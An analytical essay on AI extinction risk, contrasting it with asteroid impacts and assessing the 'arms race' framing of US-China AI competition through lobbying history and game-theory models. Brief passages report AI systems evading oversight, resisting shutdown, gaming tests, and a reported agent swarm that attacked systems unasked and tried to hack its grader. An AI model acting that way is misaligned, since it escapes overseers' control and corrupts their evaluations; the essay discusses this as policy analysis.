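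The economist Daron Acemoglu (2021) begins *Artificial superintelligence beyond our control poses great risk* with the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, a natural risk that he contrasts with the human-made risk of AI. Ord puts the risk for the coming century at one in a million from asteroids and comets and one in ten from unaligned AI. Acemoglu thinks superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon. He is more concerned about lost jobs, surveillance and misinformation, which he blames on the choices of a small group of technology executives. If he is right, laws and public pressure can change those choices, and they could also change choices that carry a risk of extinction.

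AI also differs from an asteroid in that companies expect to earn a great deal from it. A government that restricts AI has to take on those companies and give up some of the technology's benefits, whereas it would only have to pay for the mission to deflect an asteroid, and no industry would lobby against it. Many experts don't want governments to restrict AI. In the 2023 survey, 38 per cent of researchers said that faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35 per cent said slower progress would.

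In *Don't Look Up*, a technology billionaire wants to mine the comet for profit, and Tegmark uses him to mock people who say superintelligence is too valuable to prevent. But the billionaire did not make the comet, and a law against mining it would have left it on the same course. A law that makes AI developers liable for harm, or requires them to pass an inspection, acts on the source of the danger. The asteroid metaphor makes this ordinary kind of regulation easy to overlook.

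Tegmark accepts that aligned superintelligence could help to end disease and poverty. That is a reason to build AI differently, which is the purpose of alignment research. Planetary defence has no equivalent, because nobody designs asteroids and deflecting one only prevents the impact. Advocates who want money for alignment research should be careful with the asteroid metaphor, since it leaves out the benefits of building AI well.

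An asteroid also takes no notice of plans to stop it, so engineers can calculate in advance what a deflection mission will do. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) gives the change in the asteroid's speed as:

Δ*V* = *βVm*/*M*

Here *m* is the spacecraft's mass, *V* is its impact speed along the asteroid's path, and *M* is the asteroid's mass, about 290 million kilograms. The factor *β* allows for debris that flies off backwards and adds to the push. The paper uses a value of 3, consistent with the results of NASA's DART mission, which crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid in 2022. If a 25-kilogram spacecraft hits at 10 kilometres per second, the asteroid's speed changes by about 2.6 millimetres per second. Over four years this shifts the asteroid by about 1,000 kilometres, three times the change in speed multiplied by the time, because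 the push also changes how long each orbit takes.

Nobody can write such an equation for a safety measure in AI. Scribner lists hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown among the abilities an AI system would need to cause a catastrophe. A test that the system can recognise may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere, so some alignment research looks for tests that a capable system cannot game. This also weakens Gowers's sum, which multiplies eight billion people by 0.1 per cent, because it is hard to know whether a given project lowers the risk by that much, or at all.

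A forecast about AI is also partly a forecast of how people will respond to such forecasts, whereas the probability of an asteroid impact doesn't depend on people's response, at least until they launch a spacecraft. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave it a 2 per cent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 per cent if progress is rapid. Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything on that scale could happen.

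With 2024 YR4, astronomers knew the day of the possible impact before they had a good idea whether it would happen. AI researchers can't supply a date. In the 2023 survey, their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead, the year was 2116. A government that expects a date may postpone its rules until it has one. It could instead pass rules that apply whenever a system shows a dangerous ability.

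The blogger Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, raises a different objection, which is that warnings about AI seldom make the hazard clear. Risk analysts multiply a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. With an asteroid, the hazard is a rock of a certain mass and speed. If the fear is that AI will help someone design a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and better public health would protect people whoever designed it.

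Tegmark answers part of this with the example of the West African black rhinoceros. People drove it to extinction because they were more intelligent and had other uses for its habitat and horns, and the rhinos could not have predicted how it would happen. If superintelligence poses a similar threat, the lack of a detailed scenario is not reassuring. Without one, nobody can prepare a defence at the point of impact, as people can for a virus, so work on the AI systems themselves becomes more important.

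### The deflection dilemma

Planetary defence could create its own danger, one that resembles AI more closely than the film does. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that anyone who can reliably push an asteroid away from Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. Many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so an attacker would have more to choose from than a defender would ever have to stop. Sagan and Ostro feared that the ability to deflect asteroids might therefore be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. They wanted astronomers to find and track asteroids, but thought it unwise to build deflection systems before they were needed.

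If Ord's estimate of the natural risk is right, even a perfect defence can remove only a one in a million chance of disaster per century. The world would be safer without the defence if it created a greater chance that a government, a terrorist group or a careless operator would bring down an asteroid of that size. Such an attack would be difficult, because very few large asteroids come near the Earth, steering one would take years, and other countries could see it happening and intervene. A state that wants to destroy its enemies already has nuclear weapons. Misuse is therefore very unlikely, but its probability could still exceed one in a million.

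In this dilemma, as with AI, the danger comes from a technology that people choose to develop, and the same knowledge can protect or destroy. Safety depends on who controls the technology and on the order in which people build things. Those who hope that aligned AI will protect humanity from engineered pandemics and hostile machines are proposing something like a deflection system. They have a better case than the asteroid engineers, because the other existential risks in Ord's estimate come to about one in 15 for the century, far more than the one in a million for asteroids. But he put the risk from AI itself at one in ten. On those figures, the proposed protection is more dangerous than all the other risks combined, until someone makes it safer. Applied to AI, Sagan and Ostro's advice would be to measure the danger and work on safeguards first, and build the most powerful systems later.

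The parallel is imperfect because Sagan and Ostro were concerned with what people might do with the technology. Tegmark and Hubinger most fear that AI will escape from its operators, which a deflection rocket cannot do because it has no aims of its own. Companies also aren't competing to sell asteroid deflection, so a decision to wait would be much easier to keep than with AI.

### How advocates can answer

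Advocates who use the asteroid metaphor can accept all these differences and argue that most of them strengthen their case. If people would pay to stop an asteroid they did not launch, they should be even more willing to refrain from building something just as dangerous. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument without the metaphor in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they hold that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the extinction they expect. Governments would have to agree on what to forbid and be able to check that others comply, but nobody would have to invent the equivalent of a way to deflect an asteroid.

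Advocates can also say that whether a threat is external depends on who is looking at it. Tegmark writes that "no player can pause alone." A small country with no large AI company, or a citizen with no say in one, can't stop the technology by giving it up, so for them AI does arrive rather like an asteroid. One person interviewed for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) resented the idea that somebody in San Francisco might decide that his two-year-old son will merge with machines. He also denied that people will inevitably build every profitable technology, and thought there was still time for safeguards. The asteroid image fairly describes the citizen's position, but it is misleading when it comes from an AI company's staff or from legislators who could regulate the company.

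Tegmark's complaint that nobody is paying attention has dated faster than the rest of his argument. By September 2026, Axios was describing an online panic. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Governments had also begun to act. That June the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, and experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

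Many more people now acknowledge the threat, but they disagree about what to do. The loudest objection to a pause that Tegmark heard in 2023 was "But China!" The asteroid metaphor does little to answer it, because no country expects to gain by being the first to reach an incoming asteroid.

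## The arms race: how the image entered AI policy

The objection "But China!" comes from a different image, the arms race, in which states keep adding weapons because their rivals do. One of its best-known early uses in AI was a warning in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which AI and robotics researchers published in July 2015 and more than 34,000 people have signed. The letter described the key question as "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". It was about literal arms, machines that choose and attack targets without human intervention. The signatories thought a global race was virtually inevitable if one major military power pushed ahead. They argued that such weapons need no rare or costly materials, so every large army could mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would soon have them too. They wanted a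 ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

Ten years later, the White House opened its AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a later statement by President Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The researchers of 2015 had hoped to prevent a race over one class of weapons, whereas the White House assumed that a race over AI in general was already under way and aimed to win it.

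Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. They looked for any description of AI as a contest, such as an arms race, a "battle for talent" or a "Sputnik moment". The number of such articles rose, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015.

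CSET also sorted the articles by purpose. Most writers used the competition frame to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to motivate a change or criticised it. Those who used it to motivate change came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense in the United States, and from the French and Russian governments abroad. The findings are provisional, and three English-language outlets can't show how people in China talked about AI. But they do count against the idea that technology companies invented the race image, because journalists were already using it when more people began using it to call for change.

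### How the race reached Washington

The fullest account of who asked for what is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by Yi-Ling Lu in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. It draws on a study Lu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. Lu dates American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Soon afterwards, a sponsored article by a defence contractor and a think tank described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". Its writers wanted the country to hurry, whereas Ord uses the precipice to urge caution.

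Companies found the comparison useful early on. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Lu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a project to build AGI that resembled a secret weapons programme, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over users' data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones.

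A second group of ideas came from people who study the risks of advanced AI. Three of these ideas became popular in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. "Short timelines" means that AGI will arrive soon. "Fast takeoff" means that it will arrive suddenly. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Together they make a strong argument for haste. If AGI is near, there is little time to negotiate. If it comes suddenly, a country a few months behind may have no chance to catch up, and if the winner's advantage lasts, the runner-up loses permanently. The argument is much weaker if any of the three is wrong. With a slow takeoff, for instance, the runner-up has time to copy the leader.

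Lu describes how these ideas spread. Jason Matheny researched existential risk at Oxford before serving on the National Security Commission on AI. In 2021 the commission called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. WIRED credits him and several others with the key work behind the Biden administration's controls on chips for China. Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky helped lead, funded CSET, the RAND think tank and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres.

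In January 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had made a similar case to a House subcommittee, and in 2022 his company had received a $249 million contract from the Defense Department. The advertisement described a war rather than a race, which implied higher stakes because the loser of a war may not survive.

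### How well the lobbying account holds up

Lu's evidence for what companies said is good, because much of it comes from their own advertisements, testimony and submissions. Her account of why officials acted is harder to confirm. Transformer includes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) among the things the Biden administration restricted in October 2022, but *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes those controls as aimed at computing hardware, with further restrictions in 2023 and 2024. The administration also announced the controls a month before ChatGPT appeared, and Lu says its senior members became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Fear of AGI can therefore explain only part of the original decision, though it may explain more of what followed.

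Lu's evidence for the administration's private thinking is an Axios report that "every background conversation" with senior officials came back to China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the same passage at greater length, including the reporters' remark that the officials were also worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs. The conclusion that nothing else matters is the reporters' summary of what unnamed people "basically said", and the two works count as one piece of evidence for it because they quote the same report.

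Better support comes from *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses first connected lightly regulated AI with American values and with the country's lead over its rivals, and several senators then took up the idea. One chief executive warned senators against adopting regulations that China had put in place. His argument made regulation suspect because a rival had it, and had little to do with speed. The order in which people spoke doesn't establish that the witnesses persuaded the senators, some of whom surely distrusted China already.

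By August 2024, Grace Werner had noticed the same shift in the companies' public statements. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) wrote that the leading laboratories had once spoken of benefits for all humanity and now spoke of an adversary who might get there first. She attributed the shift partly to political calculation, because she thought rivalry with China was almost the only argument that could win money from both parties in Congress. But she also found in the early writings of Altman and of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game.

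Funding doesn't show who is sincere either. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so the same foundation has paid for work on both sides of this argument.

### The case for winning

People who want to win the race argue from facts that most of their critics accept. China has said it wants to lead in AI. AI has military uses, and a country that falls far behind in those uses may be unable to defend itself. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei says that if Chinese projects led, they would take risks with alignment that American companies are trying to prevent. He adds that even if nothing went wrong, the Chinese Communist Party could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The investor Marc Andreessen, who disagrees with Amodei about safety regulation, wrote that "the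 single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

The other half of the case is that the leader sets the rules. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells AI to armed forces, says that America must dominate "and set the rule of law". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the real threat to AI safety is any other nation setting the global standard. This is a direct answer to people who want safety rules, since it implies that they should first want an American lead. The argument is incomplete, though, because a country can lead by dropping its own rules, and then it has no good standard for others to copy.

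Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he complains that "lead" is left vague. Different countries might be ahead in the best models, cyber defence, robotics and the number of factories that use AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) made much the same complaint seven years earlier, when it called machine learning a bundle of technologies and asked what anyone was racing towards.

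Because the word "race" doesn't specify what winning means, officials who all want to win have disagreed about whether to sell chips to China or withhold them. Many of Biden's officials saw AGI as the finish line, so they tried to deny China the chips needed to reach it. Several of Trump's advisers think AGI is not close. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls export controls misguided.

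People who describe AI as an arms race agree more about what has to happen at home, where they treat data centres, power stations, military contracts and government purchases of AI as urgent. OpenAI's submission for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data. Copyright claims, safety tests and diplomacy can then all look like time given away to Beijing. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing".

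### The race and state AI laws

Bills in American states gave companies their first real chance to use the argument against a law. In 2024 a Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. Andreessen's firm financed a website telling residents that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) records that the moratorium's supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race without it. They also had a practical point, since companies spend more on lawyers when they must obey 50 sets of rules instead of one, but the moratorium would have removed the state rules without putting any others in their place.

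The ten-year length of the ban on state rules also fits badly with the most urgent version of the race argument. If AGI may arrive within a few years, the ban covers the whole period in which anyone could write rules for it.

Abiri, a law professor, asks whether deregulation would help a country win an AI arms race, leaving aside whether there is one. He argues that it would help only if three things are true: extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies down, and a faster country is more secure. He doubts all three. Against the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

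This is a strong reply to anyone who promises a lasting lead through deregulation alone. It is weaker against people who believe in a sudden takeoff, because they need a lead of only a few weeks if it comes at the right time. Abiri's claim that good rules can speed up innovation is also less certain than it sounds, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. His third point is the strongest against believers in a takeoff, since the AGI they hurry to build may be impossible to control.

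People can use the arms race image and still support regulation. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium while calling for tighter export controls, and he thinks a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. Funding for those who use the image to argue for deregulation has kept growing. A political fund started by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million to back sympathetic candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

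### Harm from the words alone

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which shared the best paper award at a leading conference on AI ethics, separates two dangers that people usually treat as one: an actual race to develop AI, and the description of AI development as a race. An actual race may lead developers to cut corners on safety and may raise the risk of war. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as China's announced ambitions and companies' competition for a small number of talented researchers, but they asked AI researchers to look for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation.

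Talk of an arms race can itself do harm because the rival hears it too. In Werner's account, American executives tell Congress that whoever leads in AI will hold irreversible power. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have to catch up or stop the Americans, perhaps by cutting off the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. Either response then confirms the original warning.

How much of this has happened is uncertain. Werner's examples of Chinese retaliation, such as limits on exports of gallium and germanium and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund, followed American export controls, so they are at least as much a response to policy as to rhetoric. The best anecdote about the effect of rhetoric comes from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. One Chinese participant told the meeting that the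 plan's opening line made life very hard for anyone in China who was arguing for guardrails. American advocates of regulation have a similar problem, since they have to answer the objection "But China!" at home.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". His evidence about what China is doing is relevant to whether the contest has the incentives of a race. He also co-authored the study behind Lu's article, so the 2018 warning and the 2026 account of lobbying are not independent.

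In June 2026 Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection arguing against the arms race frame. Its contributors have different concerns. Verity Harding, who directs the project, thinks competition between nations is inevitable, but fears that calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and pushes aside countries such as Britain. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, describes how domestic pressure can keep states in a contest that their security doesn't require. Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, worries about complacency, which is close to what people who believe in the race say.

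*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests that the metaphor persists because people project competition between companies onto countries. The leading AI companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight, since one firm's market share is another's loss. But the metaphor leads most countries to believe they must choose between the United States and China, when they would do better to identify which chips, models and data they depend on and reduce their vulnerabilities. This seems right for Britain or Vietnam, but it is less useful for the United States and China, whose companies are ahead and which have to decide whether to slow down.

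### Pacing the frontier

Amodei has made the most prominent attempt to slow down without giving up the race. In January 2026, as Semafor reported, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Later that year he proposed that the government regulate the most advanced models as it regulates aircraft. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities.

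He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. In the first step of his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

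By Bauschard's account, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If American companies led by eight months and then worked at half speed while Chinese companies carried on as before, the lead would be gone after 16 months, and the Americans would have gained eight months of delay. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Werner put the lead at about a year in 2024, so by Amodei's rule the United States could gain about one extra year at most, and only by giving up its whole lead. This helps to explain why Amodei wants export controls as well as pacing, since controls lengthen the lead. This calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep their speed, but if they depend on copying American models, a slower leader would slow them too.

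In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace overall. He still rejects a pause, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Yet he also writes of slowing down "at this most treacherous stretch of the journey", an image very close to Ord's ledge. He treats the dangerous path as a reason to slow down and the race as a limit on how much.

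Amodei has long used a third image, saying that Anthropic wants to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. He now explains that this means adopting good practices that competitors will copy to attract staff and customers, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that the method works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this as a revealing admission. He argues that Anthropic is running a race to superintelligence in order to run the race to the top, and that it draws others into both.

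Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected that Amodei's company was winning that competition and should not be trusted to set its speed. But in December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception of his proposals for a law as chilly outside Anthropic, although Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also says it wants to pace AI development.

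China's answer matters more than either company's. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to put the idea on the agenda of their September talks. Three weeks later, Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Amodei tells American readers that the United States can slow down in coordination with others without losing its lead, but those are the terms China has least reason to accept.

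## Whether competition in AI has the incentives of an arms race

The terms China would accept depend partly on what it expects to gain by racing. Companies and governments are plainly hurrying to build AI, but that doesn't show that hurrying is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, imagines chess champions playing fiercely in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but that is a bad strategy for anyone who came for a prize. Similarly, a contest to build AI is an arms race in the strict sense only if each side does best by building faster, whatever the other does, even though all would gain if all stopped.

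Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify endangering others and giving up on agreements with rivals, who supposedly have too much to gain from speed to ever slow down. If racing doesn't benefit even the country doing it, its citizens bear the risk for no gain, and its rival might be glad to stop.

Grace compares competition in AI to several cities each rushing to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so a city has no reason to want the biggest horse just because its neighbours are hauling in theirs. She adds that with AI, people are fairly confident that there are agents of some sort inside, but not at all confident that they are loyal.

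The Trojan horse makes it obvious that the winner may lose, which the word "race" obscures. It is less accurate about who gets hurt, because soldiers inside a neighbour's horse would sack the neighbour's city, whereas an AI system that escapes control in one country could harm all the others. Grace's 2023 essay for Time gives a better picture of this shared risk. A crowd stands on thin ice, and everyone could reach riches on the far shore by stepping carefully. One person thinks that sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, but that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too.

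### What each side gains by stopping

An arms race in the strict sense is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example with arbitrary payoffs, two countries each choose whether to race or stop. If both stop, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Yet both would be better off if they both stopped.

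Now suppose that racing may cause a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 10, whichever country caused it. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, each country's expected payoff falls by 2 whenever any country races.

| Chance of disaster | Stop, rival stops | Race, rival stops | Stop, rival races | Race, rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
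| 20% if anyone races | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | Copy the rival |
| 20% if one races, 35% if both do | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1.5 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

In the middle row, each country is better off stopping if the other stops and racing if the other races. With these numbers, it should stop if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to stop. In the last row, each country is better off stopping whatever its rival does, because a second racer adds so much danger that joining the race leaves even the country that joins worse off.

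The total danger matters less here than the danger a country adds by racing. If its rival has stopped, a country gains from racing only if doing so creates less than a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If its rival is racing, it gains as long as its own racing adds less than ten percentage points to the risk, however high that risk already is. So a government can consistently believe both that AI is extremely dangerous and that its country should race. Anyone trying to change its mind would have to show that its country's racing makes a disaster much more likely, or that the rival would stop.

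The example also shows that sharing the danger makes racing more tempting, which the Trojan horse leaves out. If a disaster struck only the country that raced, a 20 per cent risk would make stopping better in every case, because a country that stopped while its rival raced would keep its 1, but would expect 0 if it raced too. On thin ice, a country that stops can still drown if its rival races.

Grace also points out that a company's payoffs can differ from everyone else's. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the companies' researchers and investors may care a great deal. If the chance of disaster in the example were 5 per cent, racing alone would be worth 3.5 to the racer, more than it would get by stopping. A bystander who gains nothing from either winner would lose 0.5. Racing can therefore benefit the people who choose it while harming nearly everyone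 else, and calling it an arms race makes their private interest sound like a national one.

Even in a true arms race, governments are not necessarily stuck racing, because they can talk to each other, unlike the players in a game-theory table. Grace observes that they can make commitments, check whether others keep them, and regulate. In the row with no risk, a penalty worth more than 1 for anyone who races would make stopping the better choice in every case. It would be difficult to detect the racing and collect the penalty.

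Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make the case at length with tables like these. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change one number at a time. They lower the value of both sides racing, because a race would be more dangerous than its supporters admit. They then lower the value of racing alone, because the winner might not dominate anyone, and raise the value of mutual restraint, because countries that cooperate could reduce the danger together. The result resembles the middle row above.

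Most of the work is done by that last step. After the first two changes, a country does equally well by racing or stopping if its rival stops, and still does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense, but a cautious government would still have no reason to stop. Their case therefore needs cooperation to be worth having, not merely racing to be dangerous. (In fairness, they ask readers to look only at the order of the numbers, and they leave out the possibility that extinction would be far worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen their side.)

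The reasons to think that haste adds danger are more persuasive than the tables. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, or use its help, before a more capable one arrives. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous abilities, and finding such an ability is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

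Supporters of racing can reply that alignment research needs capable systems to study, and increasingly to do the research, so slowing AI would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede part of this but argue that better AI will not by itself produce a treaty that removes the loser's motive for war, or keep powerful systems away from people who would misuse them. Legislation and negotiation take time, and they don't speed up just because AI development does.

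### How teams trade safety for speed

Countries and companies usually choose how careful to be, rather than whether to race at full speed or stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

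A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *es*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs a little more risk, which costs it ε/*n*. At the point where nobody wants to trim any further, the gain equals the cost:

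*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, every team takes full precautions. The winner is less careful when there are more teams or more enmity, and more careful when *µ* is larger, because skill then decides the contest and teams gain little by cutting corners.

Disaster is more likely when teams know their rivals' progress. If all capabilities are public, the best team always wins. It sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*, which is just low enough to deter the runner-up from trying to win, so the danger grows as the lead shrinks. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to have a chance of winning, which strong teams don't need to do. The table gives the chance of disaster that the formulas imply when *µ* is 2.

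| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams nearly always increases the danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, because more teams make the winner less likely to be one of the weak ones that take risks. If *µ* is 4 and *e* is 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

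In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers were close to the safest case in their model, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. But companies now publish test scores and overtake one another on public rankings from month to month. In the model, risk is close to its highest when the lead is narrow and everybody can see it.

Governments still have reason to share some information with each other. The dangerous knowledge in the model is about capability, whereas treaty inspectors would mainly need to know whether the other side is taking the precautions it promised. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can undermine trust, and trust lowers *e*. They recommend merging teams and agreeing on common aims. Inspections would still reveal some information about capability, so verifying precautions conflicts to a degree with keeping capability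 secret.

The model can't show that AI is an arms race, because it assumes the main features of one: the first AI is decisive, precautions always slow a team down, and no team can decline to build. It does show that, even under these assumptions, the danger ranges from nothing to near certainty, depending on how many teams there are and how much they mind losing to each other.

### Whether AI is a weapon

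The term "arms race" also implies a competition over weapons. In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile or a tank. Countries may be competing to adopt it across their industries, and their armed forces are certainly competing to use it, but he says this doesn't fit the traditional definition of an arms race.

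His own history suggests that the loser of such a contest can suffer badly. In 1790 China produced about a third of the world's manufactures and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe produced 62 per cent and China 6 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. So a government has reason to fear falling behind even if AI is not a weapon. But Europe's lead came from decades of putting machines to work throughout the economy. In that sort of contest, a government should hurry to put AI to use across the economy, and its country loses little if it spends a few extra weeks testing a model.

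James Lewis, in an article for the think tank CEPA, adds that there is no agreed way to measure who is ahead. Navies could count battleships and missiles, but there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement among experts about which ones matter, that a careful selection will support any story. He thinks the mixed evidence points to an American lead, but he takes the lack of a clear measure as a reason to drop the phrase "arms race". Rendall and colleagues draw a more worrying conclusion, that if two countries can't measure the balance of power, each may believe it would win a war. Ignorance made everyone safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but the only disaster in that model is an accident, so it doesn't cover a war between rivals who misjudge each other.

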